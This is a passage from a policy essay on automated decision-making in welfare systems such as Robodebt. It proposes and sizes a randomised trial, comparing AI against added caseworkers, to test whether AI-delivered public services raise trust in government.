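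| Appeals did not fix the system | Australia and the Netherlands | Quite possibly |
| People could not see the reasons | All three | Possibly, and the reasons may be harder to find |

A language model could have avoided Robodebt's basic mistake. Given a student's payslips, it could detect that she earned nothing in the months when she claimed benefits, and it could write a letter explaining which figures disagreed and how to correct them. But the department decides whether the model may issue a debt when she doesn't reply, and a department under pressure to save money could make the same choice again. Robodebt was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

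Appeals may work less well against a system that uses a language model. Robodebt used one formula for everyone, so once a court rejected it, lawyers could identify every debt that depended on it. A language model might misread a payslip in one case and overlook a letter in another, leaving no single error for a court to strike down. Claimants would then have to win their cases individually, and most people don't appeal.

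The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, a plain explanation of how the process works, and a body with the power to audit it. It also recommended that departments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publication would have exposed the flaw in income averaging at once, since anyone who has worked irregular hours can see it. Publishing a language model would reveal far less, so an auditor would have to test it on thousands of cases whose right answers are already known.

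The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and government workers* reports that technology companies sincerely believed AI would improve services, but practitioners and researchers saw little evidence that current systems were reliable enough. They pointed out that wrongly refusing a benefit can be a matter of life and death.

Human review doesn't solve the problem by itself. A reviewer with 200 cases a day and no explanation of the model's scores will accept almost all of them. The Dutch staff who received flagged applications were in a similar position, because they knew that the model had rated a family as risky but not why.

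### Whether repair and apology can restore trust

Bad experiences might do little lasting harm if governments could make up for them. Dutch researchers were able to test this when an independent regulator was about to announce its own error. They measured trust five days before the press release and ran an experiment two days after it. The release, in which the regulator apologised and described improvements, did not lower trust in the regulator. Newspaper articles about the same error made people think the regulator was less competent, but no less honest or well-meaning.

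This supports the case for admitting mistakes early, though the readers were not the people the error had harmed. Robodebt also differed greatly because ministers and officials defended the scheme for years. An apology made after a court defeat may sound more like a concession than an admission.

Among the 429 people in the Australian police study who had dealt with the police between the two surveys, fair treatment raised trust in police fairness by about as much for those who had started with little trust as for those who had started with a lot. An encounter's outcome affected views of police effectiveness more among people who had thought the police ineffective. However, people with less trust were less likely to rate an encounter as good. Good treatment may therefore build trust among distrustful people when they recognise it, but they may recognise it less often.

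Compensation can repair some kinds of harm better than others. *Compensating citizens for poor service delivery* distinguishes economic losses, such as money and time, from social losses, such as status and esteem. A refund returns the money, but someone the state has called a fraud has also lost standing with family, employers and perhaps a bank. The Perrys got US$6,000 back, but that could not undo their bankruptcy.

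A partial remedy can also fail when new evidence emerges. Australia's 2021 Robodebt settlement repaid people based on what was then known. The Royal Commission's documents later suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility, and the court set the settlement aside. About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the new A$475 million compensation fund, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. That averages A$3,800 each before deductions. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should start before the end of 2026.

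Trust in Australian public services returned to its peak even after a failure on this scale, which is the best evidence that trust can be repaired. But good service alone may not be enough. In the same survey, 28% of people who distrusted public services in 2025 were nonetheless satisfied with them, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025*.

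## What study could settle the question

A randomised trial could show how the quality of public services affects trust in the state. A survey can find people who are satisfied with services and still distrust the state, but it can't show how much they would trust it if services were worse. Dutch researchers have run a trial on a related question. A 2015 law let municipalities vary some of their welfare rules to see what worked, and the city of Nijmegen randomly assigned claimants to different schemes and measured their political trust. Those on the new schemes came to trust local government more. Of the several explanations the researchers tested, only satisfaction with the policy accounted for the rise.

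Nijmegen changed its rules, not its technology, and trust rose mainly in the level of government that ran the scheme. The same method would still work for studying an AI service.

### A trial with three groups

The best service to test is one that is slow now and that people depend on, such as disability benefit renewals, because the ministers' claim is most likely to hold there. If much quicker renewals did not raise trust in the government, quicker parking permits probably wouldn't either.

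The government would divide the country into areas and draw lots to put each one in a group:

- **AI:** the benefits office uses AI to read documents, answer questions and draft decisions.
- **Staff:** the office spends the same amount of money on extra caseworkers.
- **Current service:** nothing changes until the trial ends.

The staff group is needed because services that adopt AI usually change in other ways too, as the US Social Security phone line did. A trial that compared a well-funded AI service with a neglected office would mix the effect of AI with the effect of money. The AI budget should include all costs, such as licences, training and the pay of officials who check the results.

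Even this comparison mixes the effect of faster service with people's reaction to a machine. To separate them, every decision letter in the AI group would disclose the use of software, in the opening paragraph for a random half of recipients and at the end for the rest. Both halves would get the same service, so any difference in trust would come from noticing that software was used.

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, already explains how to do most of this. It lists three things an evaluator can randomise: who gets access, when they get it, and who is encouraged to use it. Randomising the timing suits a national service that would reach areas in stages anyway. A budget or a scandal would then affect both the areas that have the new service and those still waiting for it.

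That protection matters a great deal. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) calls distrust of government information one of the most significant problems in democratic governance and cites the latest yearly fall in Americans' trust in the federal government. That fall was three times the change this trial would be designed to detect, so it would hide the effect in any simple before-and-after comparison.

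A lottery among individual claimants would be cheaper than the regional trial, but the losers may benefit too. If AI clears the simple cases in an office, caseworkers have more time for everyone else, so the losers' decisions also speed up and the lottery understates the gain. It also would not measure the effect on people who only hear about the service. A lottery is still a sensible place to start, and the government could pay for the regional trial only if the winners came to trust the agency more.

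The service must also carry the same name in every group, as an experiment in Nairobi shows. Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026), in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, told people about a new online portal for county services, randomly describing it as the work of the phone company Safaricom, the county government, or both. People who heard that Safaricom was delivering it were more willing to use it but trusted the government less. The effect came mostly from those who already distrusted the government. If the AI group's portal carried a company's logo and the staff group's letters carried the department's, the trial could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the logo.

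### What to measure, and who should ask

The outcomes follow the order of the chain, so that if trust in parliament doesn't move, researchers can see where the effect stopped.

| Outcome | Measure | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting times and errors | Office records, plus independent reviewers who decide a random sample of cases again without knowing who or what decided them first | Throughout |
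| Satisfaction | Rating of the last renewal, 0 to 10 | 3 months after the decision |
| Credit to the state | "Who was most responsible for how this went?" | 3 months |
| Trust in the benefits agency | 0 to 10 | 3 months, 1 year, 2 years |
| Trust in the civil service | 0 to 10 | The same |
| Trust in the national government and parliament | 0 to 10 | The same |

The reviewers measure trustworthiness. If trust and errors both rose, the government would have gained trust it didn't deserve, and the published results should make that clear.

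The study would need to ask about politicians and officials separately. A World Bank chapter on measuring trust criticizes public debate for relying on "trust in government" questions that largely capture opinion of whoever is in power. The study might also ask about distrust directly. de Blok (2026) did so in *Public Service Experiences, Trust and Distrust*, surveying more than 11,000 people in eight European countries and randomizing the order of the statements so that no answer consistently influenced the next.

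Someone other than the benefits office should run the surveys, ideally the national statistics office. Claimants whose income depends on the benefits office may not want to tell it that they distrust it. A pop-up survey at the end of a chat reaches only people who finish the chat, and AI may change who finishes. It also misses non-users and asks about trust when the service is freshest in people's minds. An independent interviewer can ask about parliament first and mention benefits later, if at all.

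It also matters whether the people running the study have a stake in the result. Code for America's *How Effective Service Delivery Can Build Trust in Government* reports that people in Minnesota felt differently about government after a better experience of applying for benefits. The finding is encouraging, but Code for America, a non-profit, worked on that service and had reason to hope for this result.

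A study could take its questions about trust from the OECD's 2017 guidelines, which include model questions that statistics offices can add to household surveys. In 2026 the OECD listed an update as forthcoming, meant to turn trust from an experimental measure into a formal standard.

### How many people the study needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as "scores the government 6 or more", the usual formula is

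People per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share who trust the institution without the new service and p₂ the share with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the "power") and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 40% to 42%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,500 people in each group. For a rise from 45% to 50.6% it gives about 1,250.

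The OECD's regressions associate rises of roughly those sizes, in trust in the national government and the civil service respectively, with a one-standard-deviation increase in satisfaction. An increase that large would raise the share of satisfied users from 67% to 93%, well above Luxembourg's share. Detecting the effect of a smaller improvement would require a far larger sample, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

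| Rise in satisfaction | Share satisfied | People per group, national government | People per group, civil service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 67% to 93% | 9,500 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 67% to 83% | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 67% to 77% | 105,000 | 13,800 |

The regressions may also overstate the effects, since they don't establish cause. The OECD lost between 20% and 40% of its observations to missing answers and neutral scores. A cautious planner would treat the top row as the minimum for the trial.

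All these figures assume that everyone in the survey uses the service. If only one adult in five does, a 2-point gain among users becomes a 0.4-point gain in the population, and the trial needs about 236,000 people per group. That is 25 times as many, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the share of people who use the service (1 ÷ 0.2² = 25). The two groups together would need 472,000 people, about seven times as many as the OECD surveys across 33 countries, at roughly 2,000 each.

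Dilution would be severe in a study of GOV.UK Chat. The app that contains it had 563,000 registered users in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). That is about 1% of British adults, and they have to opt in to use Chat. If all of them used it and trusted the government 2 points more as a result, a survey of the general population would need about 94 million people per group to detect the effect, more than live in the country. Inviting a random half of the public to try Chat, as the guidance on encouragement allows, wouldn't help much unless the invitation persuaded a large share of them to use it.

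Researchers could survey users in all three groups, but they can't simply interview whoever used the service, because an easier system may draw in people who would otherwise never have applied. Benefit renewal dates are known in advance, so before the groups are assigned by lot, the statistics office could list everyone due to renew in the next six months, then follow those people in all three groups. A smaller sample of everyone else would be enough to detect a large reaction among non-users, but not a slight one.

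Two other choices save money by reducing the sample needed. Comparing average scores instead of the share above 6 uses more of the information in each answer. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and everyone's score moves by the same amount, a comparison of averages needs about 5,600 people per group to detect a change that takes 9,500 with the share above 6. Interviewing people before the trial helps more. If a person's scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49), which cuts the sample needed by about half.

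### The effect of randomising areas

People in the same area resemble each other. They share an economy, a local newspaper and often a party, so a hundred interviews in one town contain less information than a hundred scattered across the country. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people interviewed in each area and ρ (rho) is the fraction of the variation in trust that lies between areas. Suppose ρ is 0.02, which is an assumption. With 100 interviews per area, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, and 9,500 people become about 28,300.

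| | Areas per group, 100 interviews in each | Areas per group, 500 in each | Fewest areas possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National government, +2 points | 284 | 209 | 190 |
| Civil service, +5.6 points | 38 | 28 | 25 |

The last column shows the minimum number of areas, which is the sample without clustering multiplied by ρ. With fewer areas, no number of interviews would be enough. A trial that randomised the 12 regions and nations of the United Kingdom could not detect even the effect on trust in the civil service. A trial that randomised local councils could comfortably detect that effect, but not the effect on trust in the national government, because three groups of 190 would need 570 councils and the country has fewer than 400.

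The government could switch on a digital service by postcode district, of which there are about 3,000, instead of by council. Earlier interviews also help, because they remove lasting differences between areas and leave only differences in how trust changes. If that cut ρ to 0.005, the minimum for the national government would fall from 190 areas per group to 48.

### What the results would mean

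Researchers should publish their criteria for success before the first area switches to the AI service. Otherwise a department with six outcomes and three survey dates will find a favorable result to report. The comparison below is between users in the AI group and users of the current service after two years.

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in the national government and in parliament are both clearly higher | The strong claim, that better services raise trust in representative institutions |
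| Trust in the agency or the civil service is clearly higher, and the data rule out a 2-point gain for government and parliament | A weaker claim, that better services raise trust in the bodies that provide them |
| Users are more satisfied, but the data rule out a worthwhile gain even for the agency | Neither claim |
| Waiting times and errors did not improve | Nothing about trust, since the trial never tested it |

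"Clearly higher" means that the 95% range for the gain is entirely above zero. With 9,500 people per group, that range extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, so an estimated gain smaller than 1.4 points wouldn't count as clearly higher. If there is no true gain, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain. If the range includes both 0 and 2, the result is inconclusive, and ministers should not describe it as a failure or as promising.

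The strong claim requires trust in both government and parliament to rise, which makes it harder to pass by luck but also makes a real effect easier to miss. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting each rise and the two moved independently, the chance of detecting both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. In practice they move closely together, so the chance would be nearer 80%.

The gain can be attributed to AI only if trust also rises more in the AI group than in the group served by extra caseworkers. If extra caseworkers raise trust as much for the same money, good service builds trust and AI is one way to provide it. If trust rises more in the caseworker group, meeting a person may be part of what people value.

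Passing the first test would show that AI can improve services enough to raise trust, and that a government with enough services to improve might achieve a larger gain. It would not mean that trust had been rebuilt, since a 2-point gain among a fifth of adults is 0.4 points for the country. The researchers should also report separately on people who began with scores of 0 to 4, whose trust ministers most want to rebuild.

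### How close existing evaluations come

The closest plan in Britain is to evaluate One Login, a single account for government websites. The Evaluation Task Force's *One Login Evaluation Plan* (2025) lists higher trust in government digital services as one of the programme's long-term impacts. For most outcomes, the evaluation would compare services that have adopted One Login with similar ones that haven't, and later randomise the order in which the remaining services join.

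The plan would measure trust less rigorously, through the OECD's national survey, which it classes as a non-experimental method. The cheaper version of the first stage doesn't survey users. A national survey of that kind can't separate the effect of One Login from everything else that happened in the same two years. According to the plan, randomising users isn't feasible either, since each service would have to run its own trial. But the plan does include a useful check, which is to calculate the smallest effect the trial could detect and drop any outcome for which that effect is implausibly large.

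The government's AI guidance has a worked example closer to GOV.UK Chat, in which an imaginary department adds AI to its website's chatbot. The example has no control group, and its main outcomes are satisfaction and calls to the helpline, not trust in government. An official who followed it would therefore stop at the second step of the chain.

Other trials measure different outcomes. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* (Leigh and Wong, 2024) is a registered study of staff in policy jobs, and *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Carey et al., 2024) is a registered study of two office tasks. An American team ran a randomised trial of AI help for officials who decide unemployment claims, but it used historical cases, so no claimant could have noticed a difference.

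The Behavioural Insights Team (2024), a consultancy that began inside the British government, ran an online trial with about 5,000 members of the public. Participants did tasks either without a chatbot or with one of four chatbot designs, including one that flagged the risks of AI. The team asked them about their trust in AI. With roughly 1,000 people in each group, such a trial can detect only changes in trust in government of about 6 points or more, three times the effect in question.

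Funding for a better study may exist. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, has funded eight evaluations of AI in government and social programmes, according to its *January 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026). Its stated interest is in helping people and reducing poverty, but a trust survey would add little cost to a trial that already had a control group. The British government's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, gained a section on interventions in particular areas in 2026, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

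Some countries already collect part of the data. *Trust in Digital Government* (2025), from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, draws on a yearly survey by the national statistics office. New Zealand's Public Service Commission has asked about the drivers of trust in the public service every quarter since September 2023. A quarterly survey suits a staggered launch because it would measure trust in each batch of areas before and after the change. New Zealand would still need many more respondents per area than a national survey normally has.

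### What could go wrong

The trial is most likely to fail for political reasons. The last areas must wait at least two years after the others switch so that researchers have a comparison group when they test whether the gain has lasted. Most ministers will be reluctant to tell an MP that her constituents can't have the faster service until after the next election. They will also face pressure to launch everywhere if early results look good, or to stop if they look bad. They would find it harder to overrule a statistics office that held the survey contract and had already announced the publication dates.

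An election in the middle of the trial could change the result, although it would not bias the comparison, since every group votes on the same day. People who credit a service to a government they support may stop doing so when the other party takes over, and the trial would then measure the average of two different effects.

People in postcode districts still waiting for the new service may read about it in the news. If a quarter of the gain in trust reaches them this way, the measured difference shrinks to three quarters of the true one, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1.8, from 9,500 to about 16,900. Researchers can at least check for this by asking people in those districts whether they have heard of the service.

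The AI will also change over the two years. Keeping the same model throughout would make the experiment cleaner, but it would mean testing an obsolete one by the end. It would be better to test the policy of using AI, let the department upgrade when it normally would, and record which model handled each case.

Rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose 9,500 people use the AI service and it falsely accuses none of them of fraud. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 9,500, or about one in 3,200, which would mean nearly 1,600 false accusations among five million users. The independent reviewers would have caught Robodebt, because income averaging went wrong in a large share of cases, but they would probably miss a fault that affects a few hundred people with an unusual combination of circumstances.

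The trial also would not capture what happens when newspapers find those people, since a national scandal lowers trust in every group alike. It would therefore measure the gain from AI without a scandal, and a minister would have to weigh that gain against the risk of one. If the trial found a gain of 0.1 points across the whole population, and a scandal would lower trust by 0.5 points for as long as the gain lasted, the policy would reduce trust on balance if the chance of a scandal were above one in five.

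Finally, trust may take longer to form than any trial can run. After two years, someone who renews a benefit once a year has had two good experiences, against perhaps thirty years of earlier ones. Areas that joined early can be compared with areas that joined late for some time after the full launch, which would show whether four years of better service do more than two. But if the trial found no effect at two years, people could still argue that a generation raised on good services will be more trusting, and that could not be tested until after the minister who commissioned the trial had left office.
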